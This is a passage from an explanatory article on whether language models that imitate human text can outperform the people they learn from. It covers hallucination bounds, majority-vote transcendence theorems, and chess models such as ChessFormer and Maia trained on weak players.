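Even so, a model that is superhuman at prediction does not necessarily write superhuman text. Given the opening of an ordinary essay, the ideal model writes good and bad essays in the same proportions as people do. Its extra ability appears only when the prompt contains clues and the next words depend on something the author knew. Given a detective story up to "The murderer was", it would name the culprit more reliably than most readers. Given the methods section of a paper, it would produce each possible result as often as such experiments do. The scientists may not have been able to predict those frequencies before they ran the experiment.

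### How far training gets towards the optimum

An objective can reward an ability that no training run produces. Finzi and colleagues tested this with small language models and artificial data whose entropy they could calculate. Some of the data came from "rule 30", which repeatedly updates a row of 0s and 1s. Each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbors. Running the rule forwards is easy, but researchers believe that running it backwards is hard. When the model had to predict the final row from the initial one, its loss fell to the entropy, so the divergence was practically zero. When it had to predict the initial row from the final one, its loss stayed above the entropy.

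In a second experiment, the researchers hid some of the 32 starting cells and had the model predict the row that resulted after four steps. The model reached the lowest possible loss, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if it were in effect trying every combination. With a few more hidden cells, no realistic compute budget would be enough to reach that loss. Nobody expects a language model to reverse hashes for the same reason.

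The result was different when the missing information could be inferred with little computation. In this experiment, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols using a table that set the probability of each symbol given the one before it. The model was given only part of the table. It learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence itself, and its loss fell to the theoretical minimum for doing both. Because the generating program had the whole table and never had to estimate anything, Finzi and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a method that was not part of the process behind its data.

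This experiment supports Yudkowsky's argument more strongly than the examples of primes and hashes can, because the model acquired the extra ability. The data were artificial, though, and the ability was a simple form of counting. The experiment doesn't show how many of the inferences that would help predict human text have shortcuts a network can find.

Yudkowsky also notes that people spend hours composing text that a model has to predict in a fixed number of computational steps per token. He presents this as a reason the task is hard, but it is equally a reason to expect models to fall short of the optimum.

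### When the author knew something the model does not

If the author knew something that the earlier text does not reveal, the model can only guess it. The guess does no harm while the model is only predicting someone else's writing. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the model generates text itself, its own guesses can mislead it.

In one example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert was told.

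1. When the model has to choose a box, it gives each a probability of 0.5, which is correct.
2. Software samples one of them, say box 1.
3. The model now predicts what is in box 1. In every record the open box held the prize, so it predicts a prize with probability 1.
4. The correct probability is still 0.5, because the choice was random and says nothing about where the prize is.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model treats its own choice as evidence about hidden causes, as if the expert had made it. More training on the same records does not help, because the model already fits them perfectly. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's output as an intervention, which can inform conclusions about later events but not about hidden causes. That requires knowing what causes what, which the records alone do not show. The problem also shrinks when the model can observe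 enough to identify the situation.

This does damage only when the hidden fact is something outside the text. If the ideal model in the spelling example happens to misspell a word, it goes on to write like a careless speller. That is harmless, because over many documents it produces careful and careless ones in equal numbers, as in the corpus. But an author who writes "She was born on 12 May" has usually looked up the date. A model that has never seen the date can write an equally confident sentence, and will then continue as if an informed author had written it.

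Such false but plausible statements are known as hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts, they got three different wrong dates. They argue that pretraining leads to errors like this even if every statement in the training text is true.

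Their proof relates writing true statements to recognizing them. It uses a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and it counts the model as judging a statement true if the model gives that statement more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misjudges statements, less two corrections that are usually small. A model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so the model can do no better than chance on a person whose birthday it has never seen.

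Kalai and colleagues give a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once estimates how many the training data missed altogether, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The bound has limits. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already found no statistical reason why pretraining should cause hallucinations about facts that appear repeatedly, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* similarly says that spelling errors disappear as models grow, while errors about a pet's birthday do not.

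A model could avoid hallucinations by always answering "I don't know", but it would predict text very badly. The bound applies to models that are calibrated, meaning roughly that their probabilities match how often things occur in the text. Kalai and colleagues show that cross-entropy loss pushes a model towards calibration in the sense their proof requires, because a model that isn't calibrated in this sense could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. They reprint a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

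Copied mistakes and invented birthdays therefore have different origins. The error in "The key to the cabinets are" is part of p, so a model that fits the text better will still reproduce it. An invented birthday is part of the divergence between the model and p. If the text contained only true birthdays, a model that matched its distribution exactly would never invent one, though Kalai and colleagues say that such a match would take a prohibitive amount of data. These inventions can make a model worse than every one of its sources, since each author may have been right about the few birthdays they mentioned.

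### People and models as predictors of text

In 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues used an online game to test how well people predict the next token, the task that models are trained on. Sixty people, either connected with the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group, guessed each token in passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and saw the right answer after each guess. Their average accuracy across 18,530 guesses was 29%. GPT-3 scored 56%, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model with about a thousandth as many weights, beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven players who made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

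Part of the gap arose because people are unfamiliar with the way software splits text into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, but this also removed many of the rare names that models are good at predicting.

To estimate human perplexity, the researchers ran a second game with 54 players. In each round, a player saw two possible next tokens, the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small, and chose one of 11 probabilities between 1% and 99% that a given token was the real one. From these answers the researchers estimated how much probability people would give the real token out of all possible tokens. The estimated human perplexity was worse than GPT-2 small's. This result is less certain than the one for accuracy because the method assumes that all players would give the same probabilities, some players found the scoring confusing,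 and people are poor at expressing their confidence in numbers, which can greatly worsen the estimate.

The people in these games could write much better than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. The models in these games are several years old, and newer ones predict text even better. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) treat it as established that current models predict text better than human readers do.

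Their evidence comes mostly from reading times. Psychologists compare the time people spend on each word with its surprisal, which is the penalty a model would incur for that word in training. Shain and colleagues found in 2024 that reading time rises in proportion to surprisal. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) describes their study as covering more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. The relationship then reversed. Oh and Schuler found that within a family of models, the larger ones fit reading times worse, and GPT-2 small did better than the larger GPT-2 models. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same pattern in recordings of brain activity.

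The larger models give many words higher probabilities than human readers would. Oh and Linzen give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which a large model will probably continue with "Tupelo". Many readers never learned this fact or have forgotten it. A large model has trained on far more text than anyone could read, and it retains more of that text than a person would. Large models also keep an exact record of the preceding text. When a passage repeats itself, they give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, but people cannot predict those words nearly as well.

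Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for these explanations as preliminary, and some of it conflicts. Several studies improved the fit by limiting a model's access to earlier words, but *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reported the opposite. The explanation based on memory for facts has stronger support, because the mismatch is largest for names and rare words. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) raises another possibility, that reading speed depends largely on simple statistics about which words tend to occur together, while larger models rely on more complex ones.

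Larger models become more like people in some respects. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared the Pythia base models, all trained on the same text, with people who had time to think. At least 100 people had suggested the next word for each of 3,085 unfinished sentences. Larger models generally ranked these suggestions more as people did. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's five most common answers included "hive", "swarm" and "wasp". The top five from the model with 2.8 billion weights included "swarm" and the apparent beginnings of "hive" and "wasp", while the top five from a much smaller model included "new".

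Still, where three in four people gave the same word, even the best-fitting model gave it a probability of only about 0.25. This need not be an error in predicting text, though Jacobs and Grobol treat it as poor calibration. People who fill in a blank tend to give the obvious word, but writers often choose another, and the training loss depends only on what the writers chose.

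## When imitation can beat the people imitated, in theory

A language model that fits its training text perfectly makes mistakes as often as the people who wrote that text. It may still do better than any one of them, for example when sampled at a low temperature, or if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Zhang et al. and Abreu et al. work out when this happens in a simplified setting, where each piece of training text is a question followed by one person's answer.

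### Why exact imitation earns only the average score

Zhang and colleagues suppose that k experts produce the training data. "Expert" here means any demonstrator, however unskilled. Faced with question x, expert i gives answer y with probability fᵢ(y | x). One expert answers each question in the data, and all of them are equally likely to be the one. The answers therefore follow the mixture

f̄(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k

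A reward r(x, y) scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An expert's reward on a test is the average score over the test questions and the answers the expert might give. Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a model that can represent any set of probabilities, so the model with the lowest cross-entropy loss is exactly f̄. This model achieves transcendence if its reward on the test is higher than the best expert's.

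Their Proposition 1 is that this never happens at temperature 1. Sampling an answer from f̄ is equivalent to picking an expert at random and letting that expert answer. The model's expected reward is therefore the average of the experts' expected rewards, both on each question and on the whole test. If three experts get 50%, 60% and 70% of the questions right, the model gets 60%. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the model can at most tie with the best expert, and only when all the experts do equally well. More data or a larger network would not help, since the model already imitates perfectly.

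The proof assumes that software samples from the model's probabilities without changing them and that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. If either assumption fails, the model may be able to beat its best expert.

### Low temperature as a vote

As the temperature approaches 0, the model always gives the answer with the highest probability in f̄. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts, though the winning answer only needs more support than any rival, not more than half of the total. Experts who answer differently on different occasions split their vote. According to Proposition 2, if the winning answers earn a higher average reward than the best expert, then sampling at any temperature below some threshold does too. This is because the output approaches the winning answers smoothly as the temperature falls, and so the reward approaches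 theirs. The proposition does not establish whether the winning answers are right.

How much a moderately low temperature helps depends on the formula. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives the usual one, which raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the same as dividing the network's scores by the temperature. Zhang and colleagues make each answer's new probability proportional to e^(old probability/temperature), which flattens the distribution even at temperature 1. If the best of seven chess moves has a probability of 40% and the other six have 10% each, the usual formula leaves the best move at 40% at temperature 1, while theirs reduces it to 18%. As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely answer's probability approaches 100% under both formulas, so the propositions hold either way. The figures below use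 the usual formula.

Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in each of two chess positions. In the first, an open position, 10% of players choose each of six wrong moves. In the second, which contains a trap, 45% make the same blunder and 3% choose each of five other wrong moves.

| Temperature | Best move in the open position | Best move in the position with a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
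| 0.5 | 73% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 24% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the best move in the open position has a probability of 0.4²/(0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.73. In the position with a trap, lowering the temperature helps slightly at first, because it removes the rare mistakes. Lowering it further does harm, because the blunder is more common than the best move.

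A single expert can be enough for this kind of improvement. Proposition 3 covers an expert who gives the best answer most of the time but picks at random a fixed share of the time. Suppose a player with ten possible moves plays the best one half the time and picks at random from all ten the other half. The player then chooses the best move 55% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A model of this player, sampled at a temperature near 0, chooses the best move every time.

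The expert's errors have to vary from one occasion to the next. Ben, from the earlier example, always dates Mozart's birth to 1760 instead of 1756. A model that learned only from Ben would give the wrong year at every temperature. Other people could outvote Ben, but only if they didn't share his mistake.

In Proposition 4, each expert is always right in one subject and guesses at random in all others. Suppose there are ten experts and each question has 20 possible answers. The expert who knows the subject contributes 10 percentage points to the right answer. The other nine spread 90 points evenly over all 20 answers, or 4.5 each. The model therefore gives the right answer a probability of 14.5% and each wrong answer 4.5%, so near temperature 0 it is right in every subject. The test must cover at least two subjects, because in a single subject the model can't beat the expert who is always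 right. The guesses must also be spread out, because if the other nine experts all believed the same wrong answer, it would have a probability of 90%.

Pooling can even produce an answer that no expert prefers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who favor different wrong answers. Suppose each expert gives the right answer 45% of the time and their favorite wrong answer 55% of the time. In the mixture, the right answer has 45% and each wrong answer has 27.5%, so near temperature 0 the model is always right. If each expert had cast a single vote for their favorite, the right answer would have received no votes. Zhang and colleagues stress that cancelling errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not have devised.

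### Independent and shared errors

The Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about the accuracy of majority votes in 1785. It applies when people choose between two options, each person has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

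The encyclopedia entry rejects the conclusion that very large groups are infallible. People who have never influenced one another can still make the same mistake, because they rely on the same evidence or share a language and concepts. One can try to rescue the theorem by taking these common causes as given, but then another of its conditions, that each person is more likely to be right than wrong, tends to fail. Among people who have all seen the film that misdates a battle, for instance, answers may well be independent, but each person is more likely to be wrong.

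Near temperature 0, an ideal model gives the most common human answer, right or wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove a similar result for sampling many answers from one model and returning the most frequent. As the number of samples grows, the result converges on the model's most likely answer. If that answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the error more likely.

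They measured this on 500 mathematics problems, using 256 answers to each from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had also trained to follow instructions. A single answer was right about 27% of the time, and the most frequent answer about 45% of the time. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems but made up more than half of the answers for only 20%, so when the vote succeeded, it was usually because the wrong answers were split among several alternatives. All the votes came from one model, so the result illustrates how voting works but does not measure how often people make the same errors.

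Shared errors can also make a group less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test in which the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reveal which one.

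### Skill selection

Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so it is unrealistic to assume that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption and write g(i | x) for the probability that expert i answers question x. An exact imitator then gives more weight to the experts who write more about the question.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. Each writes 90% of the text in their own field and 10% of the text in the other's. On a legal question, the model answers like the lawyer with probability 0.9 and like the cryptographer with probability 0.1, so it is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same holds for cryptography. On a test split equally between the two fields, the model scores 82% and each specialist scores 50%,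 so the model beats both at temperature 1, without any sharpening.

Proposition 1 still holds, because it covers only cases where the experts contribute equally to every question. If the lawyer and the cryptographer each wrote half of the text in both fields, the model would score 50%, the same as each of them. Zhang and colleagues note that transcendence may become possible when experts contribute unequally.

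Abreu and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 gives a necessary condition for a model to beat two experts, a and b, in this way. Let r(a) and r(b) be the experts' expected rewards on a question, and g(a) and g(b) their shares of the text about that question.

1. On any one question, the model earns g(a) r(a) + g(b) r(b). Since the shares add up to 1, it beats expert a by g(b) [r(b) − r(a)], which is negative where a is better.
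2. To beat a on the test, the average of g(b) [r(b) − r(a)] over all the questions must be positive.
3. To beat b, the average of g(a) [r(a) − r(b)] must also be positive.
4. Adding the two averages shows that the average of [r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a) − g(b)] must be positive.

Broadly, whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. In the example, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in both fields. It is always zero when everyone writes an equal share.

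The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the lawyer is right 90% of the time in both fields, the cryptographer is right 10% of the time in both, and the lawyer writes 90% of all the text. The product is again 0.64, but the model scores 82% and the lawyer 90%. For selection to work at temperature 1, the experts must also have different strengths. Even then, the model cannot beat the best expert on any single question, because its reward on each question is a weighted average of theirs. If the first test had covered only law, the lawyer would have scored 90% and the model 82%.

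Selection can also make a model worse. If the lawyer and the cryptographer each wrote 90% of the text in the other's field, the model would score 18%. Cunningham suspects that on conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, the people who write most are often the least accurate. For example, Cunningham reports that in October 2023, when asked about the characteristics of Virgos, GPT-4 listed them as though they were facts.

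When the people who know a subject write most of the text about it, this selection can protect a model from shared errors. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often have the same misconceptions, so an equally weighted vote may fail. In the example with the two specialists, the right answer has a probability of 82% in the mixture, so it would win near temperature 0 even if all the wrong answers were the same.

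### Skill generalization

Denoising and selection only help with questions that someone in the training data has answered. Abreu and colleagues use the term skill generalization for when a model correctly answers questions that appear nowhere in the training data and that no single expert could answer. Suppose one expert knows who wrote each film and another knows which awards each writer has won. Neither can say which awards the writer of a particular film has won. A model that learns from both has the necessary facts, but it still has to combine them.

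Abreu and colleagues describe a simple case in which imitation would beat the people imitated. The training data contain two-step questions that a single expert can answer. The model can memorize each answer separately, or it can store the individual facts and look up two in a row. Suppose there are 1,000 individual facts, and the ability to combine two lookups adds as much complexity as 50 more entries. The second method then requires the equivalent of at most 1,050 entries. If the training data contain 5,000 different two-step questions, memorizing the answers requires 5,000 entries, so a learner biased toward the simplest solution will learn to combine facts. It can then also combine facts from different experts. With only 600 two-step questions, memorizing is simpler, and the learner will fail on new combinations.

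The argument works only if training favors the solution with the fewest entries. Real networks don't store facts in tables like these, so experiments have to show whether they behave the same way. A model can also make the task easier by first writing down the intermediate answer, here the name of the film's writer. Each step is then a question that one of the experts could answer, so the task requires selection rather than generalization.

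### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Cunningham, who proposed the four grades of exceeding people, also lists five ways an imitator could exceed them. Three closely match Abreu and colleagues' categories. The table gives the highest grade each mechanism can generally reach. Strong means matching the best single person over a whole test, and super-strong means matching whoever comes closest on each question.

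| Mechanism | Closest counterpart | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Denoising | Strong |
| Specialization | Selection | Strong |
| Interpolation | Generalization | Super-strong |
| Priors | Partly generalization | Super-strong |
| Tacit knowledge | None | Super-strong |

Cunningham uses "removing noise" to mean giving a consistent average answer where people's answers vary. For numbers, software would have to sample many answers and take their mean. A low temperature would instead favor the most common answer, and there isn't one when Ann, Ben and Cara each give a different year for Mozart's birth. As noted earlier, such averaging sometimes reaches even the super-strong grade. Through specialization, a model could match the person with the closest answer on every question only if all the text about each question came from whoever knew it best.

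Cunningham illustrates interpolation with a linear model, which hotel prices make easier to follow. Ann and Ben both know that a room with breakfast and parking costs $100. Ann also knows that it costs $88 without breakfast, and Ben knows that it costs $92 without parking. Neither knows the price of the room alone. A model trained on what they write can infer that breakfast costs $12 and parking $8, so the room alone costs $80. This works only if the prices simply add up and the model generalizes as if they do. Cunningham's real-world examples include translating between two languages when no one speaks both. In 2023, though, Cunningham had not found a clear-cut question that a language model could answer and no human could.

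"Priors" are the assumptions a learner uses to go beyond its data. As a hypothetical example, if astronomical records contain a cycle that no astronomer has noticed, a model with different priors from people might pick it up. Its answer could then depend on the wording of the prompt. It would predict what a person would say if asked where Venus will be on 16 June. But if given the beginning of a record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it would predict the observation itself, possibly more accurately than any astronomer. The preference for simple solutions that Abreu and colleagues describe is also a prior, so this mechanism partly overlaps with generalization, but they say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

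Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their judgments but cannot explain. Many people can tell whether a text is persuasive without being able to write a persuasive one. A model that has learned to predict their judgments could search through many possible texts for the one they would find most persuasive. Predicting the judgments is imitation, but the search is an additional step, often done through post-training on human ratings.

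Super-strong performance is possible in theory, but Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, thinks models that learn from human judgment can answer questions up to the limits of human expertise but "rarely beyond", though the work on transcendence describes some exceptions. Cunningham expects models trained against the real world, for instance on answers that software can check, to produce more new knowledge.

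### Assumptions that real text breaks

The theorems treat each answer as a single choice, but a language model writes answers one token at a time. Suppose 40% of people date the Battle of Agincourt to 1415, which is right, 32% to 1346 and 28% to 1356, the years of two other English victories over the French. If a model imitating them writes each year as two tokens, the first token is "13" with a probability of 60% and "14" with a probability of 40%. Near temperature 0, the model writes "13" and then "46", which is wrong, even though the right year is the most common answer. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the chance of the right year from 40% to 31%. Squaring the probabilities of the three complete years and rescaling them would instead raise it to 47%.

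Karan and Du prove that the two procedures differ in general. To approximate sharpening whole answers, they repeatedly rewrite part of an answer and tend to keep versions that are more probable under the base model. According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), such methods do not sharpen whole answers accurately with a realistic amount of computation. Even an exact method would favor probable wordings rather than probable meanings, so a correct answer that people phrase in 20 ways could be chosen less often than a wrong one that everyone phrases the same way.

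Zhang and colleagues also assume that the training data cover every possible question. This assumption fails even in chess, which has so many possible games that most positions after about the fifteenth move are new. A new position has no recorded votes to count, so the model has to generalize from similar positions. Most long passages of text are also new. With limited data, a model may also invent answers that none of its experts gave, such as a false birthday, and the theorems do not account for such errors.

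The theorems assume that the experts are anonymous, but a real prompt contains clues about who is writing. At a low temperature, the model therefore gives the most common answer among writers of that kind, which may be better or worse than a vote of all the writers.

Cunningham adds that people record only some of what they observe, which tends to make a model less accurate than they are on questions outside its training data. People also write down guesses. If Ann had guessed the prices she didn't know and published them alongside Ben's correct ones, the model would have learned a mixture of the two. It could then do worse than Ben on questions he could answer.

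## Experiments in which the demonstrators' skill is known

Ordinary text is a poor test of these theories because nobody knows how skilled its writers were. A base model that answers a hard question correctly may have cancelled out many people's errors, or it may have learned the answer from one well-informed page. Some researchers have therefore built training sets from demonstrators whose skill they measured or chose. They can vary the sampling temperature, the number of demonstrators or the kinds of mistakes in the data, and see how the model's score changes. This lets them identify causes, but only on narrow tasks, such as choosing chess moves, recalling invented facts or answering yes-or-no questions.

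### Chess models trained on weak players

Lichess, a free chess site, gives every player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. Zhang and colleagues used these ratings to test their theorems. They trained three language models, each with 50 million weights, on Lichess games from 2023. The models, ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, are named for the highest player rating allowed in their training games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports an average Lichess rating of 1525, with 5% of players below 1000, so ChessFormer 1000 learned from some of the weakest players on the site.

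The models received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without the rules, the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, at three reduced levels. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than that of any player they had learned from. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theorems predict. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap. The largest gain was about 500 points, from the level of the site's weakest players to roughly that of its average player.

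To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001. At each of the model's turns, they also sampled 100 moves from it at temperature 1, and they used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. They repeated the comparison for a temperature of 0.75.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Plays the best move | Plays one of the five best moves |
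|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The lowest temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points. Most of this came from large gains in a few positions, some of them over 5 points. Weak players often play sensibly for many moves and then make one serious mistake. If different players make different mistakes, a low temperature removes most of them. Zhang and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of novel solutions. ChessFormer 1000 still missed the best move in 70% of positions.

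### Why ChessFormer 1500 did not improve on its players

Zhang and colleagues think the games of the stronger players were not varied enough. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. To check how varied the games were, they sampled a million from each training set and, for each position that occurred more than 100 times, measured how evenly the players' choices were spread over the legal moves. The choices were most varied in the set capped at 1000 and least varied in the set capped at 1500. *UniMaia* (2026), which describes a newer model of human play, also found that the moves of higher-rated players are generally easier to predict.

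This evidence is indirect. Positions that occur over 100 times are mostly from the opening, while many decisive mistakes come later. Moves may also vary less because players have all found the good one, in which case voting works well, or because they agree on the same bad one, in which case it fails. The measurement does not distinguish between these cases.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which they could directly control how much the experts varied. Five artificial experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a randomly distorted version of the correct rule, and a simple model learned from 10,000 of their answers. The model beat the best expert when the temperature was low and the distortions were large. Larger distortions make the experts more varied, but also less accurate and so easier to beat.

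Another possible explanation is that a network of this size cannot play much better than 1500 without the board position as input. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model with the same number of weights on 16 million Lichess games whose average rating was 1690. It scored 64%, counting draws as half a win, against Stockfish's lowest level, which is rated about 1300. That score corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, so the model played at about 1400, below the average rating of its training data. The comparison is rough, because Karvonen used a different rating scale and far fewer games than Zhang and colleagues. Training larger networks on the games capped at 1500 would help distinguish between the two explanations.

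The quality of the players still mattered at a low temperature. In *CHSM8* (2026), a newer chess model scored 89% in 200 games against ChessFormer 1500, a lead of about 363 rating points. Both models always played their most likely legal move. The paper says a large gap was to be expected, given the cap on ChessFormer's training data, though the models also differ in other ways.

### Maia as a committee of players

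In a separate project, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and two other researchers came across the same effect while trying to build programs that play like people. They trained nine networks called Maia, each on the games of players in a narrow rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. Unlike ChessFormer, these networks receive the position on the board. Each network is best at predicting the moves of players rated close to its own band.

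The Maia team aimed for accurate imitation, but every Maia chess model plays better than the people it imitates. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. One snapshot of Maia 1100's Lichess profile shows a rating of 1510 for rapid games, and another shows 1459 for blitz, which is faster. Both ratings are more than 250 points above those of the players in its training data, who were rated between 1100 and 1199. Bot ratings are only a rough guide, because people choose whether to play bots and may play differently than against a person.

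Maia also shows why voting has limits. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. Blunders this predictable must be common among players of a given level. In one position that Anderson and colleagues discuss, the networks predict that players rated below about 1500 will make a tempting but wrong pawn move, so a vote among those players would choose the wrong move.

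Weak players often find good moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how many moves ahead Stockfish could search, to test whether weaker versions would be better at predicting human moves. Stronger versions made better predictions for players at almost every level. Maia did better still, matching up to 53% of human moves, compared with about 38% for Stockfish. One likely reason is that Maia can learn players' typical mistakes as well as their good moves.

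*Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human chess moves to date. Maia-3's architecture is called Chessformer but is unrelated to the models of Zhang and colleagues, despite the shared name.

### Models that play down to the level of a game

If a model predicts moves partly by estimating how good the players are, it may play worse than it can. Karvonen looked for such an estimate inside two chess models, the one with 50 million weights and another half its size. The test used linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity. Partway through a game, a probe on the larger model could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a network with random weights. The training text contained no ratings, so the model must have learned to estimate skill because this helps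 it predict moves.

Karvonen then changed the estimate. He averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 games between weak ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the model's activity should make it treat a game as one between stronger players, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The table shows the larger model's scores against Stockfish's lowest level, each from 5,000 games.

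| Start of the game | Model unchanged | Estimate raised | Estimate lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Random opening moves look like the work of very poor players. A probe classified 99.4% of games that began this way as low-skill, and the model then played badly, as it must to predict poor players well. Raising the model's estimate of the players' skill restored much of its strength. The same change helped only slightly in games with a normal start, perhaps because the model was already playing about as well as it could.

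Karvonen's result is evidence that a base model has no single level of skill. It is stronger evidence than a correlation would be, because Karvonen changed the model's activations and observed the effect on its play. But the change may have affected more than the skill estimate, and it did not make the model better than the players in its training data.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that imitates a weak player still contains what it would need to play well. They studied Maia-2, a single network that takes a player's rating as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher settings. They trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the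 rating, so the network at the low setting still represented the threats that its moves ignored.

The researchers also retrained the network's final layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move, and left everything else unchanged. On new positions of the same kind, with the rating set below 1200, the network then chose the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. The network therefore had the information needed for a good move even when it was imitating weak players. But Jiao and colleagues had trained the final layer on the best moves, and had selected positions that Maia-2 could already solve at its highest setting. Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, so the experiment does not show that imitating weak players alone would have taught it to play well.

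### Invented facts

Even a beginner at chess will sometimes pick the best of the legal moves, but a person who does not know a fact can rarely guess it. To study how models combine factual knowledge, Abreu and colleagues created a fictional world. They took the structure of a large network of real facts, replaced the names with invented ones, and gave each simulated expert a version with some facts wrong. They then generated paragraphs from each expert's version, using sentences like "The capital of X is Y", trained GPT-2 on them with the usual next-token objective, and tested it on the fictional world's true facts. GPT-2 had learned English in pretraining but could not have seen these facts.

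In the denoising test, each expert knew the same share of the facts, and a wrong answer was a random name of the right type, such as another city. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to 20%, as Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues implies.

The number of experts matters because at least one of them has to know the answer. If each expert independently has a 20% chance of knowing a given fact, there is a 33% chance that none of five experts knows it (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With 100 experts, about 20 will know it, and the other 80 will give many different wrong answers. The right answer is then easily the most common, even though four out of five statements in the training text are false.

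Random errors are unusually easy to outvote, so Abreu and colleagues designed their experiment on skill selection with shared misconceptions in mind. They divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each expert different strengths. A setting called α controlled how far the experts kept to what they knew. If an expert is right about a share s of the facts in some subject, they write down each fact in it with probability

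αs + (1 − α)

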